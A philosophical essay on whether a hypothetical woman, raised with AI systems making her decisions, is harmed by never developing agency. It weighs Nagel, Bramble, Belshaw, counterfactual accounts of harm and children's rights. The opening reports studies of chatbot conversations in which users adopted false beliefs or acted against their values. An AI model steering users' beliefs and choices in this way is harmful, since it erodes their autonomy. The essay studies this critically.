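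Sharma and colleagues also analysed more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Those with a moderate or severe risk got a thumbs-up more often than average. But ratings were well below average where there were signs that users had acted against their values or adopted value judgements that were not their own. The low ratings are partly a product of the method, because the researchers often identified such cases by expressions of regret. For example, some users who had sent messages written by the chatbot later told it "it wasn't me". Users who had taken on false beliefs still gave above-average ratings, perhaps because they hadn't noticed.

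These ratings make it easier to believe that Cleo would be content, although they come from people who chose to delegate. Many people like having things decided for them, at least in the short term. The regret is more informative, because a person can feel that a message "wasn't me" only if she has some idea of what she would have written herself. Cleo has never written to a partner without help, so she has only the systems' words to go by and would probably approve of them.

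Cleo may not be disempowered under Sharma and colleagues' own definition. The definition concerns what happens to a person, not her capacities, so losing the ability to navigate by the stars does not disempower someone who has satellite navigation. Sharma and colleagues also consider it appropriate for children to defer to their parents. If the systems give Cleo accurate beliefs and act on her values, the remaining doubt is whether those values are authentically hers. Sharma and colleagues hold that people must discover their values for themselves, and Cleo has had little chance to do so. But children with human parents also absorb many of their values, so anyone who calls Cleo disempowered for this reason has to explain why learning values from AI systems is worse.

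Other users say that AI has given them more agency. *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (Beacock, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used diaries, interviews and visits to homes and offices to study 51 daily users in the United States, Germany and Singapore in spring 2025. They most often reported feeling more able to shape their lives. One business owner thought that AI had taken her from 60% of her potential to over 80%, and she kept using it after it failed to deliver a promised investor presentation. People with unstable lives tended to report the largest gains.

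Beacock and colleagues measured how capable people felt, and they warn that these feelings may not translate into lasting abilities. Many participants had the same worry. One man who had wanted to ask a chatbot for a simple sum told himself to do it in his head, because "You're getting dumb." He could tell he was slipping because he remembered being quicker. Both he and the business owner had their own goals to pursue with AI, and both were comparing themselves with an earlier self, whereas Cleo has no such self to compare with.

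### What today's students notice

The youngest people in these studies are secondary-school students. In *From Substitution to Scaffolding*, Favero, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues (2026) analysed 49 essays by students with a median age of 17 at three German-speaking schools in Switzerland. The essays were first drafts, written without AI, in response to the question "Does using AI change what it means to learn?" Agency came up in 43 of them, most often as a loss of independent effort. One student wrote, "I just didn't feel the need to actually engage my brain to think". In 39 essays students linked reliance on AI to thinking less, and in 26 they named ways AI could support thinking without replacing it, such as asking questions instead of giving answers.

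The essay question invited such reflections, and the researchers coded the answers for agency, so the 43 essays don't show how often students think about agency unprompted. Still, many of these students can describe what AI takes over from them, and some would like it to take over less. Emotion was the rarest of the main themes. The students may still have been troubled, but people can notice that they are doing less for themselves without missing it.

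These students can also compare working with AI to working without it. Someone aged 17 in 2026 was about 13 when ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, and had already learned to read, write and argue without it. Their teachers grew up without it too, and still tell them that effort matters. The EDUCAUSE Review essay on creeping dependence mentions a student who feels "stupid" when drafting without AI. That student can also compare the two ways of writing, even though writing unaided feels worse to them.

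Someone who never learned to write unaided would not feel the skill slipping away, and might find writing alone merely slow and pointless, as many adults find long division. The same could be true of making decisions. If Cleo had to choose between two flats, she might be anxious, choose badly, and reasonably conclude that AI systems should choose flats for her. Her dislike of deciding would be sincere, but it would come from never having practised.

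To find out whether children raised this way are harmed in ways they cannot identify, researchers would have to follow them for years. *Protecting and Promoting Human Agency in Education* (Viberg, Cukurova and colleagues, 2026) calls for longitudinal studies of AI in education. Participants in the workshop it reports on also asked what AI-assisted childhoods should be compared with, for example when AI takes over the homework help that parents used to give. The paper notes that rigid curricula and high-stakes tests already leave many pupils with little say, so ordinary schooling is not an obvious standard.

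The monkey experiments suggest a fairer comparison. Researchers could give some children a real say in their lessons, give others equally suitable lessons they did not choose, and compare how the two groups handle something unfamiliar. No ethics committee would allow this for a whole upbringing, but a few school subjects over a few years might be acceptable. If the children without a say turned out more fearful or less curious, it would be harder to believe that a real Cleo would be as content as the case supposes. If the groups did not differ, critics of her upbringing would have to rely more on the claim that lacking control can be bad for someone who never feels the effects.

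## Whether something can be bad for a person who does not mind it

The first reason for thinking Cleo unharmed is that what a person does not mind is not bad for her. Critics of Cleo's upbringing have to answer this if lacking control does not affect how a life feels. Philosophers have discussed the principle mostly in connection with death. The ancient Greek philosopher Epicurus argued that death is nothing to us, because all good and evil lie in sensation and the dead have none.

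People can fail to mind something for different reasons. A man whose friends mock him in secret doesn't mind because he doesn't know. Cleo knows that the systems decide for her and doesn't care, so an argument based on his ignorance may not apply to her.

### The experience requirement

The most careful version of the principle is the experience requirement. *A New Defense of Hedonism about Well-Being* (Bramble, 2016) defines it as the view that nothing benefits or harms a being unless it affects what her experiences are like.

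Hedonists have a simple reason to accept the requirement that harm must affect a person's experience. If well-being consists only of pleasure and pain, two people who felt the same pleasures and pains throughout their lives did equally well, whatever else differed. Bramble also argues from the requirement to hedonism. If harm always involves an effect on experience, he argues, the most likely explanation is that harming someone simply is affecting her pleasures and pains. But one can accept the requirement without being a hedonist. Willem van der Deijl sets out a view on which only experience matters to well-being, but novelty, compassion and aesthetic value in experience count as well as pleasure.

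Many people, including Bramble, feel that an event that doesn't change a person's experience doesn't affect her in the way that harm requires. Bramble offers an argument for those who don't share this intuition. If something could benefit people without changing their experience, it could benefit them after they died, but nothing can benefit the dead. Van Gogh and Emily Dickinson became enormously famous after their deaths, but their lives were still unfortunate.

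The argument is weaker than it looks. Alongside a character closely based on Van Gogh, *The vulnerability of the dead* describes a case in which King Priam dies believing Troy is safe, while the Greek fleet is still at sea. He is spared great anguish, but his life still seems tragic because everything he built is about to fall. Even a critic who agrees that nothing after death matters can explain that view without the experience requirement. Knowledge, friendship and agency are things a person has or does, and the dead neither have nor do anything. On that explanation, Cleo could lack one of these goods while she is alive and never feel the lack.

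### Nagel's betrayed man and contented infant

In *Death*, Nagel (1970) considers the saying that what you don't know can't hurt you. Taken literally, it implies that a man has suffered no misfortune if his friends betray him, ridicule him behind his back and despise him while treating him politely, as long as he never suffers for it. Most people find this hard to believe.

Nagel thinks that discovering a betrayal "makes us unhappy because it is bad to be betrayed". Someone who believes that what you don't know can't hurt you could reverse this and say that betrayal is bad because it hurts to find out. But if the unhappiness were the only bad thing, it would be hard to see what there was to be unhappy about. A hedonist might answer that the distress is reasonable because disloyal friends are likely to deprive a person of future pleasures. However, a woman who learns of the betrayal on her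 deathbed also has reason to be upset, even though she has hardly any future pleasures to lose.

Epicureans can also point out that the betrayed man could have found out, whereas a dead man can't. In *How Does Death Harm the Deceased?*, Cyr describes a reply by the philosopher John Martin Fischer. Suppose the man's friends employ someone to make sure he never learns of the betrayal. He now can't find out, but the betrayal seems no less bad for him.

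White would not need to intervene in Cleo's case, because she could hear all about the life she might have led and still not mind. Nagel starts from the pain of discovering a betrayal and asks what would make that pain reasonable, but Cleo would feel no such pain. The betrayed man also wants loyal friends, so a desire theorist can say that the betrayal frustrates his desire even if he never learns of it, and that Cleo has no comparable desire. A person could therefore reject the experience requirement because of the betrayal case and still consistently hold that Cleo is not harmed.

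Nagel's other main example is closer to her case. An intelligent adult suffers a brain injury that reduces him to the mental condition of a contented infant. A custodian can satisfy the few desires he has left, so he has no worries. Most people would consider this a severe misfortune, above all for the man himself, although he doesn't mind it.

Nagel then points out that the man is in the same condition as he was at three months old, "except that he is bigger", and nobody pitied him then. Pity for him now therefore makes sense only in view of the adult he used to be and the adult he could be now. Nagel concludes that most good and bad fortune belongs to "a person identified by his history and his possibilities", rather than just by his present state.

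### How far the argument carries

Cleo is not much like the injured man or the infant. The man had adult abilities and would still have them if he had not been injured. The infant has never had them and is still too young to. Cleo has never run her own life, but at thirty she is well past the age when people of Ada's generation began to run theirs.

Nagel's example combines a loss with an unrealized possibility, so we can't tell from it how much each contributes to the misfortune. If the misfortune is mainly the loss, the example applies to Ada, who gave up an agency she had used for decades. If it is mainly the unrealized possibility, the example applies to Cleo as well. To separate the two, we would need a case in which someone's development stopped before there was anything to lose, like that of the infant the philosopher Jeff McMahan describes.

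The phrase in Nagel's essay that comes closest to describing Cleo is "the cancellation of his natural adult development". "Cancellation" fits her quite well. Toddlers refuse food, pick favourites and insist on doing things themselves, and in Ada's youth these habits usually grew into the ability to run a life. The AI systems stopped that growth early in Cleo. "Natural" is harder to apply, because Nagel also thinks that blindness is no misfortune for a mole and would be none for people if it were the natural condition of the human race. Cleo's defenders can say the same of her dependence on the systems.

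The injured man has also lost far more than Cleo lacks. He can no longer follow a conversation, remember his own past or love another adult as an equal. Cleo can do all of this, so anyone who feels the same horror at her case as at his is counting losses she doesn't share. If he regained his speech, memory, curiosity and friends one by one, until he lacked only the ability to run his life, his condition would no longer be anything like death. It would still look like a misfortune, because he used to have that ability.

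Another difference is that, in Nagel's case, an injury does the damage and the custodian only cares for the person afterwards. The systems that look after Cleo also kept her from developing agency, so their good care of her now is a weaker defence than the custodian's would be.

Cleo's case is easier than Nagel's in one respect, because if she has suffered a misfortune, she is alive and can discuss it. Nagel wanted to show that death can be bad for the person who dies. Cyr reports Nussbaum's objection that the injured man is a poor guide to death because he is still alive to suffer the loss. Nagel himself imagines a sceptic asking "who is there to pity?", which nobody need ask about Cleo.

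### Pleasures that Cleo cannot imagine

The claim that a harm can go unnoticed is easy to confuse with the stronger claim that a harm need not affect a person's experience at all. Hedonists can accept that harms go unnoticed, but they reject the stronger claim, so they deny that an undiscovered betrayal is a harm.

A real person raised under full delegation could sincerely report being content and be wrong. Bramble quotes an example from the philosopher Daniel Haybron, in which a refrigerator with a bad bearing whines for so long that its owner stops hearing it. When the compressor cuts out, the owner notices the silence, then a headache, and realizes that the noise had been spoiling their experience all along. A person raised under delegation could similarly have a faint restlessness that has never stopped for long enough to be noticed. Cleo has no such restlessness, because the case stipulates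 that she enjoys her days.

Hedonists can also count missing out on pleasure as a harm. A vaccination benefits a child by preventing an illness, even if it causes no pleasure, and Wareham (2009), in *Deprivation and the See-saw of Death*, argues that events can similarly harm people by preventing pleasures. In his example, a man who dies early has 70 units of pleasure in his life but would have had 100 if he had lived longer, so his death deprived him of 30. If Cleo's life contains 70 units and a life that she ran herself would have contained 100, a hedonist can say that delegation deprived her of 30, even if it never made her feel bad.

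*Death does not harm the one who dies* quotes the philosopher Fred Feldman's example of a woman born in a country that does not let girls learn to read. She does laundry, raises children, is reasonably satisfied and dies without realizing what she has missed. She had a considerable gift for poetry, and with an education she would have been a successful and happy poet. Feldman thinks something very bad happened to her, although it never caused her any pain.

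*Death does not harm the one who dies* objects that the example assumes what it should prove, since it is unclear how a life that nobody led could make it true that this woman was harmed in the life she did lead. The paper still allows that she counts as harmed if we compare her life with the most similar one in which she was born elsewhere. It denies only that the same reasoning extends to the dead. Even a defender of Epicurus can therefore allow that a contented, living person may be worse off for having missed something.

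Feldman stipulates that the woman would have been happier as a poet. Cleo's case includes no such stipulation, and Ada's failed shop is a reminder that Cleo might not have been happier running her own life. Bramble's theory of pleasure suggests how a contented life can still fall short. He borrows Feldman's example of Porky, who spends many years in a pigsty enjoying himself sexually with the pigs and never feels bored or lonely. Bramble thinks Porky does badly even by a hedonist's standards, because he lacks the pleasures of love, learning and art. Bramble holds that these pleasures are greater than they seem on introspection, because they build up slowly and absorb people's attention. They are also more varied, and he thinks a pleasure that adds nothing new to a life does not in itself make the life go better.

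Cleo has all the pleasures that Bramble says Porky is missing. She may lack a few others, such as the satisfaction of settling a hard question herself, or of making a mess and putting it right. If these feel different from anything else she enjoys, they could be worth more to her than many more pleasant evenings. Bramble holds that a purely repeated pleasure is valuable only for its effects, such as refreshing people for new pleasures. This is hard to believe in full, since he grants that the scent of a favourite flower can be glorious even after a hundred times. The systems might also give Cleo more variety than Ada ever had, and running one's own life brings dread and regret as well as satisfaction. No one has the evidence to tell whether Cleo has less pleasure overall.

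A hedonist's complaint might also be remedied without giving Cleo agency. If AI systems could stage a dilemma so well that she felt she had resolved it, she would have the missing pleasure and the hedonist would have no complaint left. This may not be possible in practice. Bramble argues that in real life the pleasures of love require love, because an insincere partner's behaviour is always slightly off, and the pleasures of deciding may likewise require real decisions. But people who find the prospect of a perfectly staged dilemma worse than the original case evidently care about something other than how her life feels.

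Missing a pleasure is not always a misfortune either. In *Disappointment, Sadness, and Death*, Draper (1999) points out that finding Aladdin's lamp would make him far better off, but it would be absurd to call his failure to find it a terrible misfortune. Most missed benefits don't warrant distress. The exceptions include goods that a person was entitled to, could reasonably expect, or was arbitrarily denied when most others receive them. Feldman's poet fits the last description if she is compared with women in other countries, but Cleo doesn't, because nobody her age runs their own life. Agency still differs from a magic lamp, because Cleo was born with the potential for it, and a critic could argue that this entitled her to the chance to develop it.

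### Belshaw's internal changes

Christopher Belshaw's account of harm lies between Nagel's and the hedonists'. In *Annihilation* (2009), a book about death, he suggests that people who suffer harm "either undergo or are prevented from undergoing some internal change". An undiscovered betrayal changes only how other people relate to the victim, so on this account it does not harm him, and neither does slander that never reaches or affects him. But preventing a change that would have been good for someone does count as harming her.

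Belshaw's account may suit Cleo's claim better than Nagel's argument does. Learning to run her life would have changed her by making her able to weigh options, live with uncertainty and work out what she wanted. Full delegation prevented those changes. If they would have been good for her, then on Belshaw's account she has been harmed, even though she had nothing to lose and has no wish to change now. Someone who finds Nagel's betrayal case unconvincing can therefore still think that Cleo's upbringing harmed her.

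The implications of Belshaw's account for Cleo depend largely on what counts as internal. *The vulnerability of the dead* argues that his case against harm after death assumes a subjective view of well-being, because it relies on the fact that later events don't change the person's experience. If only experiences count, his account adds little to hedonism in Cleo's case. But abilities and traits of character are also internal in the ordinary sense, and a person has them even while asleep. If they count, an undeveloped ability can be a harm that Cleo never feels. Belshaw's account doesn't settle whether developing it would have been good for her, and her defenders will ask what use it would be in a life where the systems never fail.

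The account also fits the standard Cleo better than the milder one, who has learned to decide but never does. The milder Cleo already has the ability and lacks only whatever using it would have added. The lack of opportunity that sets the standard Cleo apart depends on what the systems around her do, so it is not internal to her. Belshaw's account therefore does not support a critic who thinks the real trouble is living under someone else's control.

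Anthony Brueckner and John Martin Fischer, reviewing the book, doubt that harm has to be internal. They imagine parents whose daughter dies in a hiking accident in Tibet. The parents die later the same day, before the news reaches them, and Brueckner and Fischer think her death harmed them during those last hours. Cleo's undeveloped ability meets Belshaw's condition, but if Brueckner and Fischer are right, that condition is too strict and her missing opportunity might also count as a harm.

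The philosopher Walter Glannon, whom *The vulnerability of the dead* also discusses, holds a still narrower view, that harm is a real change in a person's body or mind from a better condition to a worse one. Nagel's injured man went through such a change, but this view would exclude Cleo because she was never in the better condition.

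## Harm as being worse off than before, or than otherwise

The second reason for thinking Cleo unharmed is that she lost nothing. This reason is sufficient only if being harmed means becoming worse off than before. Many philosophers instead compare a person's life with the life she would otherwise have had, and on that comparison, a person can be harmed by missing something she never had.

### Compared with her own past

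On the temporal comparative account, a person suffers harm if and only if she is worse off than she was before. Cleo could have lost at most the independence she had as a toddler, and her life at thirty is at least as good as it was at three or at fifteen, so on this account she suffers no harm.

Ada did have agency to lose. If the comfort and medical care she gained outweigh the agency she gave up, her well-being rose and she suffered no harm overall. Otherwise, she was harmed overall. In *Harm*, Rabenberg (2015) formulates the account so that a loss in any one respect counts as a harm. On that version, Ada suffers a pro tanto harm even if delegation left her better off overall, provided that agency is part of well-being.

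There is some reason for the different verdicts on the two women. Someone whose house has burned down has suffered a loss that a lifelong tenant hasn't, although neither owns a house. Unruh points out that people who lose well-being generally have a claim to compensation, while people who merely miss out on a benefit do not.

The temporal account has more trouble with people whose lives start badly. Unruh's example is a patient who was born with a painful condition and has never been better off. The account implies that this patient is not harmed, however severe the pain. Unruh otherwise defends the comparison with the past, but adds that being badly off is also enough for harm. The example shows that a person can be harmed without having lost anything, though it doesn't show that Cleo is harmed, because she is in no pain.

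In *A Simple Analysis of Harm*, Johansson and Risberg describe a case closer to Cleo's. Bamm-Bamm is recovering from a long illness and will soon be much better off than he has been for some time. His mother, who does not want him to recover fully, gives him a drug that makes some of his symptoms chronic. Afterwards he is exactly as well off as he was just before she gave it to him, yet she has clearly harmed him. Unruh answers a similar example by saying that the patient is still worse off than before he fell ill. This reply does not help someone who thinks Cleo was harmed, because Cleo had no earlier, better condition to compare with. The systems stopped her early in her progress toward a condition she had never been in.

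Cleo may have lost her prospects. Rabenberg reports the philosopher Judith Thomson's suggestion that a fall in a person's chances of becoming better off is itself a change for the worse. At birth Cleo had a good chance of growing up to run her own life, and enrolling her with the AI systems removed it. If that counts as a loss, the second reason fails by its own standard.

Rabenberg rejects the suggestion on three grounds. It would turn every prevented benefit into a harm. It would also make it impossible to be as well off as one can be, because someone in that position has no chance of improvement and so would still lack a part of well-being. And people want good chances for the sake of what they are chances of. This last point seems the strongest, because a chance of agency that is never realized has added nothing to Cleo's life. Anyone who feels that she lost something when her prospects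 fell is probably comparing her life with the one those prospects would have led to, rather than with her past.

### Compared with the life she would have had

On the counterfactual comparative account, as stated in *Doing Harm* (Carlson, Johansson and Risberg 2023), an event harms a person if and only if she would have been better off had it not occurred. The account doesn't require her ever to have been better off. It correctly implies that the drug harmed Bamm-Bamm, because he would have recovered without it.

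For Cleo, the answer depends on how much agency is worth. Suppose well-being consists only of comfort and agency, and each has a score.

| | Comfort | Agency | Total at equal weight | Total with agency at half weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cleo under delegation | 80 | 5 | 85 | 82.5 |
| Cleo raised otherwise | 60 | 40 | 100 | 80 |

At equal weight, delegation leaves her 15 points worse off. If a point of agency is worth half as much as a point of comfort, she is 2.5 points better off. With *w* as the weight of agency, the two lives are equally good when

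$$80 + 5w = 60 + 40w, \quad \text{so} \quad w = \tfrac{4}{7} \approx 0.57$$

Above that weight the counterfactual account implies that delegation harmed Cleo overall, and below it that delegation benefited her.

Cleo's score for agency is 5 instead of 40, however much weight agency has. Hanna (2015), in *Harm*, adopts a list of ways an event can harm someone in one respect (a pro tanto harm), including by preventing something that would have been good for her in itself. Delegation prevented 35 points of agency, so if agency has any weight, Cleo suffers a pro tanto harm, even if the extra 20 points of comfort more than make up for it. A hedonist, who gives agency no weight, can deny that she suffers this harm.

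The figures are invented, and adding them up assumes that a point of comfort is worth the same whether or not one has any agency. A perfectionist might object that comfort counts for less in a life one has not shaped. The arithmetic is still useful because it shows that the critic has more to prove than the defender. A defender who values agency can accept the pro tanto harm and still say that Cleo is better off overall. A critic who thinks she was harmed overall has to justify putting the weight above 0.57, and the counterfactual account gives no reason to do so.

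Supporters count the account's neutrality between theories of well-being among its merits. De Villiers-Botha (2018), in *Harm*, argues that this neutrality is illusory, because people draw on unstated ideas about well-being when they judge whether someone has been harmed. Cleo's case gives this some support, since readers who are sure that her upbringing was harmful on this account, or that it wasn't, have probably chosen a weight without noticing.

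### A harm or a smaller gift

Critics of the counterfactual account often discuss a case by Ben Bradley. Batman buys golf clubs for Robin, but the Joker persuades Batman to keep them. Robin would have been better off with the clubs, so the account implies that Batman's decision harmed him. To most people, Robin seems merely to have missed out on a present. A defender of Cleo's upbringing can say that agency is also a kind of present, which parents in Ada's youth gave their children, and that Cleo's parents gave her comfort instead.

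Hanna accepts that Batman's decision harmed Robin, if only slightly. If someone steals medicine on its way to a patient, the thief harms the patient by keeping a benefit from her. The Joker likewise harms Robin, but only by getting Batman to change his mind. Since Batman's change of mind has the same effect on Robin, it must harm him too. Hanna suspects that people resist this conclusion because they are quicker to call an act harmful when they disapprove of it, and the Joker is a villain.

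A parallel argument about Cleo starts with parents who mean to raise their daughter to run her own life, and a stranger who secretly reprograms the household's AI so that she never learns to. Most people would say that the stranger harmed the girl. Cleo's parents brought about the same condition in her, so it is hard to see how they harmed her less, although they may deserve less blame. A defender might answer that the stranger mainly wronged the parents by overriding their plans. He did wrong them, but that is probably not all he did wrong, since few people would stop thinking the girl was harmed if her parents had died the next day.

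In *Harm, Failing to Benefit, and the Counterfactual Comparative Account*, Klocksiem (2022) tries to keep the account without condemning Batman. He separates whether there is a harm from who is responsible for it, and concludes that Robin suffers a harm although Batman does not harm him. As Carlson and colleagues explain his view, a harm is final if it is not harmful merely because of something else it produces. Stubbing a toe is harmful because it causes pain, whereas the pain is a final harm. On Klocksiem's view, a person does harm only if he is causally or morally responsible for a final harm. Causal responsibility requires starting or significantly contributing to the chain of causes that leads to the harm, and Batman's part was passive. Moral responsibility requires breaking an obligation, and Batman didn't owe Robin any clubs.

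If this works, Cleo could suffer harm without her parents having harmed her. But Carlson and colleagues raise several difficulties, one of which concerns the word "harm". Someone who performs a kick thereby kicks, and similarly someone who does something that is a harm to Robin harms Robin. It would be surprising if "harm" were an exception to this pattern.

They also ask what Robin's final harm could be, since he is not in pain. The only good candidate is a negative event, such as his not being as happy as the clubs would have made him. But if negative events count, people are harmed nearly all the time. Even a man who receives $50 is harmed by not receiving $1,000. A critic who says Cleo's harm is her not having 40 points of agency faces the same difficulty, because her not being a concert pianist would then be a harm too. The critic would do better to point to things that happened, such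 as the times a system made a choice before Cleo could.

Their last example resembles her upbringing more than Bradley's case does. Batman now has two sets of clubs, one excellent and one very good. He gives Robin the very good set, but if he hadn't, he would have given him the excellent one. Klocksiem's approach implies that Batman harmed Robin by giving him the very good set, but would not have harmed him by keeping both sets, which is absurd. The plain counterfactual account also implies that the gift harmed Robin, which Johansson and Risberg count against it.

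Cleo was also given something good. With the two goods in her life weighted equally, the adults around her gave her a life worth 85 when they would otherwise have given her one worth 100. If Robin has no complaint about his very good clubs, perhaps she has none about her very good childhood. The comparison is imperfect, because Robin's clubs are slightly worse all round, whereas Cleo has a great deal of one good and hardly any of the other. She is more like a Robin who receives an excellent set of drivers and no putter. He might be delighted with the present and still have reason to complain that the putter is missing. Defenders of her upbringing will reply that Robin needs a putter to finish a hole, whereas the systems finish everything for Cleo.

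Someone could also accept all these verdicts and conclude that harm matters less than people think. *Feit on the normative importance of harm* (2023) argues that the most elaborate defence of the counterfactual account along these lines, by the philosopher Neil Feit, does not succeed. Even if it did, the result would disappoint Cleo's critics, because if every second-best present is a harm, parents who hear that delegation harms their children learn very little about whether to avoid it.

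### If school and friends would have done it anyway

The figures of 60 and 40 apply to a case in which nobody enrolled Cleo. But if her parents had not signed the form that day, they might have signed it on Thursday. If they had refused altogether, her school might have assigned her an AI system at five, and her friends would have left everything to theirs. Suppose that in either case she would have been in the same condition by the age of twelve as she is now. Then her parents' decision made no difference to her, so on the counterfactual account it did not harm her. The school's policy made no difference either, since her parents had already enrolled her.

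In cases of pre-emption, one cause acts before another that would have had a similar effect. In Rabenberg's example, Jim breaks a man's arm, and if he hadn't, Joe would have torn it off at the same moment. The man is no worse off than he would have been otherwise, but it is absurd to deny that the broken arm is a harm. Unruh goes further, arguing that a person whose nose was bound to be broken one way or another is still harmed when it is broken.

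These examples show that "it would have happened anyway" is a poor defence. They do not show that Cleo is harmed, however, because they depend on everyone already agreeing that a broken bone is a harm, and people do not agree on whether a score of 5 for agency is one.

Hanna tries to defend the counterfactual account by borrowing Feit's idea that several events can harm someone together. Cleo would have had more agency if her parents, her school and her friends had all behaved differently. Each contribution can count as a pro tanto harm because it belongs to that group of events, even if no single one left her worse off overall. This approach suits an arrangement that a society drifted into. But a world in which none of these people delegated differs from Cleo's in many other ways, so there is less reason to trust the estimate that her comfort there would have been 60.

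In other cases, the person who acted would have done something worse instead. Johansson and Risberg describe the Joker spraying tear gas in one of Batman's eyes when he would otherwise have sprayed both. Similarly, Cleo's parents might have chosen an excellent system when the only alternative they seriously considered was a cheap one that would have left her with just as little agency and less comfort. The counterfactual account implies that the Joker did not harm Batman and that Cleo's parents benefited her.

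For free actions, Hanna therefore asks instead how the victim would have fared if the agent had not freely done anything of that type, and he defines the type by the agent's most basic intention. If a man chokes someone to hurt him, and would otherwise have dismembered him, the right comparison is with the man not trying to hurt him at all. This gives a sensible result when the intention is malicious. But Cleo's parents presumably meant to give her a good life, so the comparison would be with parents who did not try to, and almost any well-meant upbringing would count as a benefit.

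*The Question-Centered Account of Harm and Benefit* (Thieme 2024) proposes that only some alternatives are directly relevant to the question a situation raises. If raising a child to make her own decisions is always a relevant alternative to delegation, critics of Cleo's upbringing can compare it with that alternative even though her parents never considered it. Alastair Norcross holds a more radical view, that an act harms someone only relative to an alternative that the conversation makes salient. *Some Acts Really Harm* disputes this. Cleo's childhood looks deprived compared with Ada's but enviable compared with a medieval serf's. If Norcross is right, no further fact determines which comparison shows whether she was really harmed.

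Johansson and Risberg give up on such comparisons. They propose that to harm someone is to adversely affect her well-being, and they don't analyse "adversely affect" further. Spraying tear gas in one of Batman's eyes adversely affects him, whatever the Joker would otherwise have done. This works well where people can recognize an adverse effect. It doesn't settle Cleo's case, because people disagree about whether growing up without agency is an adverse effect or only an unfamiliar way to live.

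### A life that nobody led

There may be no definite answer to how Cleo would have fared. LSE's *The real problem with counterfactual accounts of harm* (2026) introduces a paper by Adam Wingårdh, a doctoral student in philosophy there. Wingårdh argues that counterfactual accounts fail in most standard cases of harm, not only in peculiar ones like that of Jim and Joe. In most standard cases, he says, it is neither true that the victim would have been better off without the harm nor true that he would not have been.

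Peet and Pitcovski (2022) reach a related conclusion from physics in *Counterfactuals, Indeterminacy, and Value*. If physical processes are chancy in the way the best physical theories suggest, then on the standard approach to counterfactuals an event's value for a person ranges from terribly harmful to highly beneficial. If a man's wallet had not been stolen, he might have had a pleasant dinner, or a bus might have hit him on the way to the restaurant. They think supporters of the counterfactual account of harm can avoid this only by adopting a theory of counterfactuals that lets them ignore atypical outcomes.

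It is reasonable to ignore the bus when asking how the man's evening would have gone. But Cleo's alternative life spans thirty years, in which ordinary events such as a marriage, a bad employer or a late diagnosis could have led to very different outcomes. Suppose that half of the lives she might have led contain 80 points of comfort and 50 of agency, and the other half contain 40 and 30. With comfort and agency weighted equally, these lives are worth 130 and 70. The average is still 100, but there may be no fact about which kind of life she would have had. If so, it is neither true that she would have been better off than she is now, with 85, nor true that she would have been worse off.

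One could instead say that delegation lowered her expected well-being from 100 to 85. Hanna allows something like this when he suggests that some acts may be only probably harmful. But Rabenberg's objection applies here too, because expected well-being concerns prospects. Poor prospects may be a good reason not to enrol a child without showing that a woman of thirty is worse off.

The claim about agency alone is more secure, because Cleo has far more than 5 points in both kinds of life. It can therefore be true that she would have had more agency even if there is no fact about what her overall well-being would have been. This kind of indeterminacy undermines the claim that she is harmed overall much more than it undermines the claim that she suffers a pro tanto harm. It equally undermines any assurance that she would have been unhappier running her own life. Wingårdh accepts that the victims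 in standard cases are harmed, and concludes that the counterfactual accounts are wrong about why.

### Hanser's account

The philosopher Matthew Hanser defines suffering harm as undergoing a certain kind of event, without comparing whole lives. As Rabenberg explains this event-based account, a person suffers harm if she loses some of a basic good, such as sight or intelligence, or if something prevents her from gaining some. Basic goods are roughly those that make many other parts of a reasonably happy life possible.

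The ability to run one's own life looks like a basic good. In Ada's youth it helped people find work, friends and somewhere to live, although Cleo got all of these without it. If it is a basic good, losing it harmed Ada, and delegation harmed Cleo if it prevented her from gaining it. We can reach this conclusion without estimating how happy Cleo would otherwise have been.

Rabenberg thinks the account finds too many harms. He imagines a friend offering him two pills, one that would make him a baseball player for the Chicago Cubs and one that would make him a player for the St. Louis Cardinals. Either would be a pure improvement, but he thinks becoming a Cardinal would be vastly better. Taking the Cubs pill prevents him from getting the greater benefit, but it doesn't harm him.

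Rabenberg compares two cases to find out which prevented benefits are harms. In the first, Bob has a cold that would clear up today, but someone warms the room and the germs survive until tomorrow. In the second, Bob is healthy and has taken a pill that would make him a superbly fit bodybuilder, but warming the room stops it from working. Bob misses a larger improvement in the second case, but Rabenberg thinks his health is harmed only in the first. He concludes that preventing a benefit harms a person if it leaves her poorly off in the respect that the benefit would have improved.

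Under this rule, Cleo's comfort can't make up for her lack of agency, because each respect counts separately. Preventing her from rising above a score of 5 harmed her if 5 is poor. If 5 is enough for someone who lives among reliable AI systems, she wasn't harmed, like the healthy man who never became a bodybuilder. We can't determine how much is enough by looking at her past or the life she might have led.

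The rule also requires that something prevented Cleo from gaining agency, rather than merely failed to supply it. The systems do seem to have prevented it, because whenever she was about to make a choice, they made it for her, many thousands of times. But if the systems were removed and nothing replaced them, the three-year-old Cleo would go hungry, not grow into an independent adult. Children in Ada's youth learned to decide because adults offered them choices, waited for slow answers and dealt with the results of bad ones. In that sense, other people had to supply agency, like Robin's golf clubs.

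Language is a helpful comparison. Babies are born with the potential to speak, but they learn to only if other people use language with them. If parents fed and cuddled a child for years in silence, hardly anyone would accept the excuse that they had only failed to provide a benefit. Whether their silence was an act or an omission seems irrelevant, because exposing a child to language is part of raising one.

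### What an upbringing owes

On Klocksiem's view, a person is morally responsible for a final harm if he had an obligation to prevent it and did not. If raising a child includes an obligation to let her learn to make decisions, Cleo's parents harmed her, even if only by omission. Without that obligation, their omission is more like Batman's.

*Child's Right to an Open Future* (2001) explains that the philosopher Joel Feinberg distinguished children's dependency rights, to things like food, shelter and care, from rights-in-trust, which adults keep for a child until she is old enough to use them. *Foundation of Child's Right to Open Future* quotes his remark that people can violate rights-in-trust "in advance". For example, cutting off an infant's legs violates her future right to walk. Cleo's parents fulfilled her dependency rights. If she also had a right-in-trust to run her own life, they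 violated it before she could object.

However, cutting off an infant's legs takes away something she has, so it counts as harm even on the temporal account. A closer parallel to Cleo is a child whose carers always carried her, so she never learned to walk. Most people would think her carers had failed her, but some of them would hesitate if everyone travelled comfortably by wheelchair and nothing required legs.

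Millum (2025), in *No right to an open future*, argues that there is no compelling case for a distinctive right of this sort, and that whatever is justified in such claims rests on the child's interests or on other, uncontroversial rights. The United Nations Convention on the Rights of the Child also makes a child's best interests a primary consideration, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Children's Rights* notes that most countries, though not the United States, have ratified it. But if parents owe a child agency only because it is in her interests, the argument again depends on how much agency is worth. Cleo's parents neglected her interests if agency is given equal weight, but served them well if it is given half weight.

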